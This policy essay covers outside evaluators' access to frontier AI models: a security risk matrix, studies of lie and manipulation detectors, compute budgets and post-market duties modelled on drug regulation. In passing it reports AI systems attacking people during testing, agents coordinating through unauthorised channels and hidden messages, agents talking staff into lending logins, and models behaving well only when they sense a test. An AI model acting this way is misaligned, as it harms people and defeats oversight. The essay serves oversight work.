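The difference between the first two channels matters most for white-box work, because records of a model's internal activity are large. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a full record takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. A developer would be reluctant to send that much information about a frontier model to an outsider. It is more practical to run the evaluator's code where the model is hosted and send back only the results.

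The Hugging Face investigators worked mainly on site, and METR's team at Anthropic uses company machines. Charnock and colleagues argue in their study of embedded assessments that employee-like access can be deeper and more flexible while also coming under stronger security controls. The company manages the laptop, the network and the building, and it controls none of these when an evaluator works remotely.

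### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluators. Google supported the project. They rated how far each kind of access would contribute to eight security problems. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" access helps meaningfully, and "low" access helps only a little or indirectly. A dash marks combinations they considered not applicable.

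| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
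| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Theft means getting a working copy of the model, while reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built it to make something similar. Manipulation changes the model, for example by planting a backdoor. A jailbreak gets around the model's safety training without changing it.

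The right to change a model's internals has the most "high" ratings, with four, but query-only access carries risks too. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to train new models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. So a developer should maintain security for black-box evaluators too, and it can't treat black-box access as the only safe option.

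The ratings are indicative, because some of the threats are hypothetical and many of the report's examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation. A "high" rating for reading internals therefore means that this kind of access would be a main route if someone did steal the weights, not that evaluators often leak them. The overall ranking is also debatable, because Hurel and colleagues name queries and evaluation results as the least risky kinds of access even though configuration has no "high" rating.

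Trade secrets are harder to protect than files because evaluators remember what they read. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even if evaluators work on a sealed computer, one who visits several developers could pass on a useful idea without copying anything.

The matrix has no column for customers' data, although Goyal and colleagues list personal and private information among the reasons companies resist giving access. The problem is worst when an evaluator is looking for unforeseen capabilities, because real conversations are one of the best places to find them. An agreement could let the evaluator directly search records of the developer's internal use, and have the developer run the evaluator's searches on customers' conversations and return the results without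 names.

Hurel and colleagues also deliberately left out harm a misbehaving model causes by itself. That was a reasonable limit for workshops held in late 2025, but it leaves a serious gap now. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while the UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, was testing it. Anyone who gives evaluators a model without safeguards, along with tools and a network connection, should add a ninth column for escape and agree in advance who will contain the model.

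### What safeguards cost the evaluator

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk in the matrix except manipulation. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. Most of the controls are sensible, but several make it harder to investigate something unexpected.

One security measure is the scoped endpoint, an interface tailored to a defined evaluation task. It reduces what a thief could take, but it assumes that somebody can define the task in advance. Reviewing query patterns can also hinder unplanned investigation, because an evaluator who has just noticed something strange will suddenly send thousands of unusual requests, as an attacker would. The agreement should require a phone call to the evaluator before any suspension for unusual queries.

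Sealed environments protect weights well. They usually rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields the data and code inside it from the rest of the machine. But if the evaluator can't export her working data, colleagues can't check her analysis elsewhere. She may also have to ask permission to install each new tool. She should at least be able to install her own software after a security scan with a fixed deadline.

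Data destruction may be the safeguard that most hinders audits for unforeseen capabilities. Suppose an evaluator tests a model and deletes the 50,000 transcripts in March, as her contract requires. In June, another developer discovers that its agents leave each other hidden instructions. The evaluator can no longer check whether the model she tested did the same. The model's developer could instead keep a sealed copy of the transcripts that neither side may change, and let her search it again when a new question comes up.

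Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, because forgotten accounts are useful to intruders. But if an account expires during an investigation, the developer gains a say in whether the investigation continues. Automatically extending access while a written query remains open would preserve most of the security benefit.

The evaluator also has to secure its own organisation. In February 2026, METR described how it does this. Only researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR requires phishing-resistant logins, restricts which programs run on its computers and audits its security at least once a year. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

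A small evaluator would struggle to match this. Even at METR, such separation could mean that two teams see the same odd behaviour in different developers' models without learning of each other's findings. Agreements could allow one named person at the evaluator to compare findings across developers, perhaps using descriptions that omit technical details.

These controls follow the principle of data minimisation, under which evaluators request only the access their evaluation needs. Hurel and colleagues want to limit "the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". Data minimisation works when everyone knows what the evaluation needs. To prepare for surprises, it is better to build more access than the current evaluation needs, keep the extra functions switched off, and agree on who can switch them on.

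### How far data and computing power can replace access

If evaluators could do equally well with shallower access and more data, developers could avoid some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network as a detector to do the auditor's job. They varied the detector's size, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and how much of the audited model it could see, then measured its performance for each combination.

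The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second looked for manipulation, where a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The third looked for lies told by language models.

For manipulation and lies, they scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a random bad response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For fairness, they measured the average error in the estimated gap, so lower is better.

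| | Fairness gap | Manipulation | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| More access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score starts at 0.50, then gains 0.08 from the raw output score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer and 0.05 from the first | Score gains 0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output and 0.01 or less from each further layer |
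| More data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with larger detectors | Score improves up to about 100 queries per model | Score gains about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Larger detector | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps beyond the smallest sizes | Score gains at most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

Access made little difference to the fairness estimates because an auditor with enough of a model's outputs can calculate a fairness gap without looking inside the model. Detecting manipulation required more access. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the detector did no better than guessing, however much data it had. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so preserves information about which input the model really received.

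The manipulation result matters particularly for structured access, because an evaluator who works through a developer's interface has to trust that the answers come from the right model and the right input. A mismatch could result from an honest mistake, such as sending requests to an older version. Some access to internals gives her a way to check for mismatches.

For detecting lies, more data nearly made up for less access. A detector with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the score was 0.98. With only the text of replies, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, where access to deeper layers kept improving the score. An agreement based on tests of one model could therefore grant too little access to the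 next.

Goyal and colleagues trained these detectors on models instructed to lie about simple facts, then tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under similar pressure picked an answer it would not normally give, scores fell to about chance for two of the models. For that kind of lie, detectors did best with log-probabilities alone and slightly worse with hidden layers.

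More data also made performance on new lies slightly worse on average when the detector could see hidden layers, while making the detector 25 times larger improved performance by about 0.03. A plausible explanation is that the extra information helped detectors learn peculiarities of the lies in their training set, possibly including traces of the instruction to lie.

### What small simulated audits cannot show

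The classifiers in the first two audits took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. They are useful for studying how resources interact, but their results are not a sound basis for setting access requirements for a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but that test covered only one audit objective and used benchmark data.

"Compute" in the study means the size of the detector, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters. Real evaluators need computing power mainly to run the audited model many times, fine-tune it and analyse its output. The finding that compute rarely helped with manipulation therefore doesn't justify a developer's refusal of an evaluator's computing budget.

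The simulated auditors also knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, which don't exist for a capability that no one has thought of. The study didn't test access to weights, training data or earlier checkpoints, or the freedom to choose each query based on the last answer. An evaluator following up a surprising result would probably rely heavily on that freedom.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective, and suggest that the parties can trade one for another. Such trades make sense for a known question like fairness, where more queries can make up for less access. When the question isn't yet known, nobody can calculate how much more of one would make up for less of another, so an agreement shouldn't let the developer substitute data for access without the evaluator's consent.

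### Access without evidence

METR had unusually deep access for its October assessment of Anthropic, yet much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers, like METR's, were significantly uncertain about how to combine it, so more access wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false.

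Others make narrower versions of this point. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

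Access alone isn't enough, but that doesn't mean deeper access can wait until the science matures. Outsiders could not have measured how test awareness changed o3's behaviour without being able to edit its reasoning. People develop methods by trying them on real models, and if only developers can do that, outsiders will have to learn the methods from the companies they evaluate. The limits of access are a better reason to fund what turns it into evidence, such as time for comparison experiments and a second team to repeat them.

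Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of attempts to disable logging. An evaluator can make 200 attempts and count how many the monitor catches, which is much more informative than reading about the monitor. But a developer won't make claims about a capability nobody has thought of, so the evaluator also needs capacity for work that doesn't test any claim.

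The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. If the evidence is ambiguous, readers learn more from two teams that disagree after seeing the same material than from a single team's best guess.

### A worked capacity budget

The Hugging Face investigators' original limit, 40 million tokens a minute, gives a sense of how much computing power an evaluator might need. It allows about 1.7 trillion tokens over 30 days of continuous use.

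A hypothetical developer's internal agents write 100 trillion tokens a month. An evaluator wants to have 1% of that text analysed, run her planned tests and keep a reserve for surprises. The amounts below are illustrative, and the last column assumes everything doubles every four months.

| Use | Tokens in the first month | Tokens per month a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing 1% of the agents' text | 1 trillion | 8 trillion |
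| Planned tests | 0.4 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| Reserve for surprises | 0.3 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Total | 1.7 trillion | 13.6 trillion |
| Average rate | About 40 million a minute | About 315 million a minute |

If the agreement fixes the allowance at 1.7 trillion tokens a month, the planned tests alone will need almost twice that after a year. The evaluator will probably cut the reserve first, because it has no scheduled use. An allowance set at 1.7% of the tokens that internal agents write would grow with the work.

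Setting an evaluator's allowance as a share of a company's compute requires a reliable measure of the total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything they run in GPU-hours (hours of use of an AI chip), along with the type of chip and the purpose of the work. They designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it could also supply the total for an evaluator's share. They estimate that with additional auditing measures the error could be about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. A company that hid 6% of its compute would reduce the evaluator's allowance by only 6%.

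The choice of total matters a great deal. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. An evaluator entitled to a fixed share of that research compute would lose about 70% of her allowance when the slowdown began, even though she might be the person checking that the slowdown was real. A share of all compute avoids this. The parties also need to weight hours by chip type, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one.

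A share of capacity doesn't guarantee when that capacity will be available, so the agreement should also set a minimum rate. It should provide separately for emergencies, because six days at the investigators' later limit of 400 million tokens a minute would use up to 3.5 trillion tokens, which the evaluator in the example would need almost a year to save from her original reserve. The investigators needed OpenAI's agreement to get their tenfold increase, but a contract can entitle evaluators to such an increase in advance.

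Fixing the formula in advance also protects evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators shouldn't accept any reward that depends on their findings. Extra computing power that a developer can grant or withhold during an evaluation could come close to being such a reward.

### Building functions before anyone needs them

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that rising security requirements would make outside access harder, and that independent scrutiny would need better technical infrastructure. If a developer waits for a trigger before building a way to inspect a model's internal activity, it will have to do so with its most valuable model and under its strictest security rules yet.

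It is safer to build the function early and practise on an older model. Twice a year, the evaluator could switch it on, run a short experiment and switch it off. A failed drill would show that the promised 14 days are unrealistic while there is still time to fix the problem. But each dormant function gives attackers another possible way in, so Hurel and colleagues recommend identifying dormant evaluation accounts. The developer can leave the function disconnected and issue credentials only for drills and real use.

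Some of these functions will never be used, and the developer's engineers will reasonably resent the effort. The parties can limit the waste by choosing functions that support many methods. The ability to run approved code next to the model is more valuable than an interface for one lie detector, because the evaluator can use it for methods that don't exist yet.

Tools that developers build for their own staff raise a different problem. A staff parity clause may entitle the evaluator to a new tool, but the tool may work only with an internal login or depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. It is much easier to allow for outside users while designing a tool than to add them later. A contract could combine these points:

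> The Developer shall reserve for the Evaluator 0.1% of all computing power it uses, measured monthly in GPU-hours weighted by chip performance, and never less than the minimum rate in Schedule 3. The Evaluator may use one fifth of this reserve for any work within the purpose of this Agreement. On written notice of a suspected serious capability, the Developer shall provide ten times the minimum rate for up to ten days, in addition to the reserve. The Developer shall build the functions in Schedule 4 within 90 days and test them with the Evaluator every six months. The Developer shall ensure that any tool its staff use to study a Covered Model works from the Evaluator's environment, with instructions, within 30 days of the tool's first use.

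The 0.1% figure is a placeholder, which the parties should replace after working out a budget like the one above. A developer short of chips will object to leaving any idle. It could use the reserve for its own work, provided it returns the capacity within a day of the evaluator's request.

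## Continuing duties: lessons from medicines after approval

A developer can keep a deep channel ready and still have no duty to tell the evaluator what it learns after the evaluation ends. Companies that sell medicines must keep reporting what they learn after approval, and regulators can order them to study a danger that nobody foresaw at approval. Medicines law is therefore a long-running attempt to regulate harms that its drafters can't name in advance, and its results are public.

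### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. If the drug caused liver failure in 1 person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* patients without a case, the true rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If ten million people later take the drug, as many as 10,000 cases of liver failure would be consistent with the trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, far more than most companies recruit before approval.

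The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If an evaluator runs 3,000 sessions and never sees an agent steal a password, a company whose agents run a million sessions a day could still have 1,000 thefts a day. An evaluator can run more sessions because each costs much less than enrolling a patient in a trial, but ruling out a theft rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many sessions.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone would recognise the harm if they saw it. The second assumption is doubtful for unforeseen capabilities. For example, an evaluator looking for stolen passwords could read a transcript in which an agent persuades an employee to lend it a login, and mark it as a pass.

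### Vioxx

Trials can also miss a harm that is common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval, and that those trials showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a few extra ones are hard to tell from chance.

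A larger trial, VIGOR, compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives heart attack rates of 0.5% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen, or about 20 cases against 4 if the groups were equal in size. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial couldn't show whether Merck was right because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief. The FDA received the results in June 2000 and changed the label in April 2002.

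The answer eventually came from a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had events such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 on placebo. That is roughly 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

More than 80 million people had used Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) mentions a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, roughly the trial's excess rate applied to 80 million people. This is probably too high, because the risk in the trial became visible only after 18 months and many people took the drug for much less time. The FDA scientist David Graham estimated 88,000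 to 139,000 extra cases in the United States alone (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004). His superior at the agency disputed the figure at the same hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

It seems the risks of Vioxx could have been detected earlier. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practitioners' records to compare each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier. With only the first two years of data, patients were about four times as likely to have one of these events while taking Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3). A more conventional comparison with other patients took three years to show an effect, and that effect was smaller. But the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator scanning thousands of combinations of drugs and harms in 2001 would also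 have had many false leads.

Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and in his experience it tended to deny that anything could be wrong. Kweder said the agency had worked "actively and vigorously" to pursue the risk. Both were defending their own conduct, but Graham's point about structure doesn't depend on who was right about Vioxx. An evaluator who has publicly called a model safe also has a reason to doubt later evidence that it isn't. An access agreement can reduce the problem by letting people who took no part in the original evaluation decide whether to start a follow-up study.

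### The American power to order a study

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order studies of approved drugs under section 505(o)(3) of the main federal drug law. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance, lists three permitted purposes: to assess a known serious risk, assess signals of a serious risk, or identify an *unexpected* serious risk when available data suggest there could be one. The FDA can use this power without the company's agreement, either when it approves a drug or later if it becomes aware of "new safety information".

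A drafter could adapt the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* almost word for word. The statute defines an unexpected serious risk as one that the drug's label doesn't list, or one that is related to a listed risk but more severe, more specific or more prevalent. This covers two of the ways an access agreement can miss a capability, because nobody listed it or because it grew faster than the parties expected. But the definition works only because every drug has a current label to compare against. An AI agreement needs an equivalent, such as a list of known risks that the developer keeps up to date.

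New safety information can come from trials, reports of side effects, medical journals, the government's own monitoring or "other scientific data deemed appropriate by the Secretary". It "may be based on a new analysis of existing information", so the FDA can act on a pattern found in old data without waiting for new injuries. The agency can also rely on evidence about chemically related drugs. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about similar models, including other developers' models. For example, OpenAI's agents organised themselves through unauthorised message boards, which is a good reason to look for the same behaviour in other developers' agents.

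The FDA can turn to the most expensive kind of study only after finding that cheaper sources won't answer the question. The order in which it must rule them out translates fairly well to AI.

| What the FDA considers, in order | What it involves | AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of side effects | Reports from patients, doctors and companies | Reports from users, staff and other developers |
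| Standard queries of health records | Ready-made searches of Sentinel, a monitoring system that draws on large sets of electronic health data | Ready-made searches of usage logs |
| A study | New analysis of patients' records, or work on animals or in a laboratory | New analysis of logs, saved transcripts or checkpoints |
| A clinical trial | Investigators decide who gets the drug | An experiment in which the evaluator controls the model's situation |

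The company can discuss the study's design and appeal the order. It must then meet deadlines for the final plan, the end of the study and the report. It must also report on any other study it does to investigate a safety issue, including studies nobody asked for. A similar duty on AI developers could be one of the most valuable for evaluators, because a developer's researchers will often be the first to see signs of a new capability.

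Two other powers let the FDA act on what it learns. It can require a new warning on the label, as the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* explains. It can also require a risk management programme, which might limit a drug to certain hospitals, require special training for doctors, or enrol every patient in a registry. The company must assess the programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, or more often if the programme requires it. That schedule would be far too slow for AI, because a capability that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in 18 months.

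### The European version

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company to tell the authorities, even without an order to do so, about any new information that might influence their view of a medicine's balance of risks and benefits. The company can't withhold such information merely because it hasn't proved that the drug caused the harm.

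Companies also submit periodic safety reports. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, each report must critically analyse the balance of risks and benefits, considering new information together with everything already known. This cumulative review can reveal a signal that builds up over several reports, none of which looks alarming alone. An AI developer that reports two odd incidents every quarter should have to discuss all eight at the end of the year.

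A post-authorisation safety study can investigate a hazard, measure its size or check whether precautions work. A company may start one voluntarily, or an authority may impose one. The EMA's safety committee assesses most imposed studies that only observe patients, according to the agency's *Post-authorisation safety studies (PASS)*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) sets out a procedure for imposing a risk management system on a medicine already on sale. The company comments in writing, and the Commission then withdraws or confirms the obligation. If confirmed, the measures become conditions of the medicine's existing authorisation, so the two sides do not have to negotiate a new one. An access agreement could likewise treat each properly ordered study as a term of the agreement from the day the order takes effect.

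### Finding a signal in a pile of reports

A doctor who sees one patient with liver failure usually can't tell whether a drug caused it. Regulators therefore pool reports and look for combinations of drug and reaction that turn up more often than expected.

Say a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also has 50,000 reports about other drugs, and 100 of those mention liver failure. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the reporting ratio is 10. A ratio this high is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure.

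The method is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to know how many people took the drug. It also works despite some kinds of under-reporting, which matters because Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. If doctors fail to report nine in ten cases of every reaction to every drug, the ratio is still 10. But if a newspaper story triples the reports of liver failure for this drug, the regulator has 60 such reports among 1,040, and the ratio rises to about 29 even though no more patients are ill.

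The method is also weak at detecting common harms. If heart attacks make up 10% of the reports about other drugs and 11% of those about the new one, the ratio is only 1.1, which could easily be due to chance. The FDA considers reports most useful for rare, serious events that occur soon after a patient starts a drug. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, fits that description well, but a heart attack after 18 months of treatment doesn't.

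AI developers have an advantage over drug companies in monitoring because their servers can record how much people use a model. An evaluator with those records can calculate a rate per million sessions instead of comparing shares of reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says monitoring relies on data about where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents occur and with what effects. The developer may have only some of this data. For instance, a hospital that builds a product on a model holds the records of patient outcomes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that such data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. It also questions whether complaints and serious incidents are enough on their own, and recommends actively looking for changes in a system's behaviour.

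Sorting the reports is a harder problem. Somebody has to put them into categories before anyone can count them, and nobody creates a category for a harm they haven't thought of. In a database of AI incidents, reports of agents persuading staff to lend them logins might end up under "user error", "security" or "other". The parties should keep the original text of each report so that an evaluator can sort them all again once somebody spots a new pattern.

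### Approving a range of changes in advance

A drug's composition stays the same after approval, but developers may update software every few weeks. Reviewing every update in full would be impractical, and reviewing none would make the original approval less meaningful over time. For AI medical devices, the FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022.

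The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the possible risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company with software that finds tumours in chest scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The company could not use that permission to start diagnosing heart disease.

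An access agreement could treat model updates in the same way, so that the evaluator has time for the changes that matter. For example, the parties could agree that the developer may fine-tune a model for a better writing style without a new outside evaluation, as long as the model's results on an agreed set of tests stay within a range. New tools, longer periods of unsupervised work or training to cooperate with other agents would require a new evaluation.

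Like a capability trigger, the plan covers only what the parties decided to measure, so it is reasonable only alongside monitoring that could reveal what the tests missed. Medical AI has not set a good example. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

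### Do companies finish the studies?

Companies have a mixed record on the studies they must do after approval. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 counts 1,636 open studies that companies were legally required to do, of which 70% were on schedule. More than half of the on-schedule studies, 616 in all, had not started and did not yet have to.

Following the studies set in one year is more informative. The table shows where studies from fiscal year 2018 stood in September 2024, at least six years later, and compares those the FDA required with those companies had agreed in writing to do.

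| Status in September 2024 | Required (316 studies) | Agreed (100 studies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Final report awaiting the FDA's decision | 6% | 6% |
| Under way and on schedule | 10% | 2% |
| Not started and not yet due to start | 4% | 0% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| FDA released the company from the duty | 20% | 13% |

Companies fulfilled agreed studies at about twice the rate of required ones, but the two groups involve different work, so the rates don't show that voluntary promises work better. The FDA requires studies of serious risks and of drugs in children, which can take many years. Agreed studies may only estimate how common a condition is among people who don't take the drug. Required studies also vary, and among those still open, 41% of studies in children were off schedule, compared with 25% of those ordered under section 505(o)(3).

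Except for studies in children, the FDA measures delay against the original schedule, even when it has accepted that a company needs more time. This makes delays look worse, but it prevents repeated extensions from hiding a late study. An access agreement should keep its original dates on record for the same reason.

Companies also failed to send 13% of the annual progress reports due. Enforcing a duty to report on a study is evidently harder than writing one, and the FDA has more means of enforcement than any AI evaluator.

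The problem has been most acute for drugs with accelerated approval. The FDA approves these on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Reforms in December 2022 let the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. They also made it easier to withdraw approval if the company doesn't carry out the trial, and required companies to report progress about every 180 days.

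By September 2024, 17% of the open confirmatory trials and studies were off schedule. It is too early to credit the reforms with that figure, partly because many of the studies weren't yet due to start. But the reasoning behind the reforms applies well to AI audits. A developer has the most reason to cooperate just before a release, so an evaluator who wants a follow-up study should ask for it to be running by then. For example, the developer could have to show that the log searches work before it releases a model to the public, instead of promising to build them afterwards.

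### Writing the duties into an AI agreement

Although it says that none of the regimes it examined fits AI exactly, *Beyond Training* (2026) calls post-market surveillance of medicines "the right model for capability monitoring", partly because a regulator runs the reporting system. Patients and doctors can report to the FDA directly, so a company can't suppress a report by ignoring it. In an AI agreement, users and employees should likewise be able to contact the evaluator without going through the developer.

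Governance documents for general-purpose AI contain the basic idea too. Both the EU's Code of Practice and a guidance profile from the US standards agency, NIST, call for monitoring after deployment, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out. A general call for monitoring doesn't give an evaluator any rights, though, and the incident triggers in American AI law are too narrow to fill the gap. The following terms adapt the medicines rules for a contract:

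> (1) The Developer shall tell the Evaluator within five working days about any new evidence that might change the assessment of a Covered Model's risks, including new analysis of old data and evidence about similar models. (2) Every three months, the Developer shall reassess each Covered Model's risks using all evidence to date, and report the amount of use, all reported incidents, and every safety study the Developer started, finished or abandoned. (3) The Evaluator may require a study if evidence suggests a serious harm that the Risk List omits, or one that is more severe or more frequent than the Risk List states. The Evaluator shall explain why existing reports and standard log searches cannot answer the question. (4) The parties shall agree on the design and dates within ten working days. If they do not, the Evaluator's proposal applies while any dispute continues. (5) These duties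 begin when the Developer's staff or automated systems first use a model. A required study extends to any later model that might cause the same harm. (6) If the Developer misses a date without good cause, it shall not give the model new users, tools or permissions until it completes the overdue work.

Suppose two customers report that an agent talked an employee into lending it a login. The Risk List covers stolen passwords but not persuasion. Under the first term, the developer must pass on the reports within a week, even if it suspects the employees were just careless. The evaluator asks for a standard search of the logs, which finds 12 similar cases in 4 million sessions. At that rate of 3 in a million, an evaluator testing before release would have needed about a million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

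The evaluator can't tell from the logs whether the agent had planned to get the login or had merely asked for help, so it requires an experiment in which some agents can finish their task without a login and others can't. If agents that don't need a login also collect one, that would be more worrying than a clumsy request for help. The fifth term requires the study to include the developer's next model, which is due in two months.

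A developer will worry that evaluators could order one study after another. The requirement to try less burdensome sources first should prevent most unnecessary studies, and the parties can also cap the total computing power and staff time used each quarter. They should exclude the first term from the cap because passing on evidence the developer already has takes little work, and a limit would let the developer stop reporting in the quarter when the most goes wrong.

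The rules also need to set the standard of evidence carefully. Graham complained that the FDA in effect treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it wasn't. That standard may be defensible for withdrawing a useful product, but it makes no sense for ordering a study, whose purpose is to find out whether the product is harmful. The clause above requires only that evidence "suggests" a serious harm.

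### Where the comparison fails

Medicines regulators learn as injuries accumulate. They could act on Vioxx only after many people had been hurt, and more than four years passed between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. With a dangerous AI capability, the first clear case might be a disaster. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug monitoring to frontier AI, addresses this by ranking findings by severity, so one very serious incident leads to escalation even if many minor ones would not. This improves on counting reports, but it still depends on an incident occurring. Near misses have to count too, and for the worst harms continuing duties can only supplement testing before use.

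A drug's chemistry is also the same in a trial as in ordinary use, but a model with evaluation awareness may behave well throughout an ordered study. Records of real use help because they capture the model's behaviour where there are fewer signs of a test, which is another reason to start with the logs. However, a model with information about the monitoring might adjust its behaviour there too.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) accepts the comparison with medicines as a rough guide but warns against pushing it too far, because drugs typically have stable compositions, while AI systems change and depend heavily on their setting. A six-year study of a drug still describes the drug that patients take, but even a one-year study of a model may describe one the developer has already retired, so the fifth term extends to later models. The paper also points out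 that researchers can establish what an AI system does without fully understanding how it works, just as they can with a drug. An evaluator shouldn't have to explain a harm before the developer responds to it. In the Vioxx case, a dispute over how to explain the VIGOR results helped delay the response.

Post-market duties start too late for AI, because a model can harm the public before its release. A drug can hurt trial volunteers before approval, but it can't reach the wider public until the company sells it. Duties that began at release would not have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

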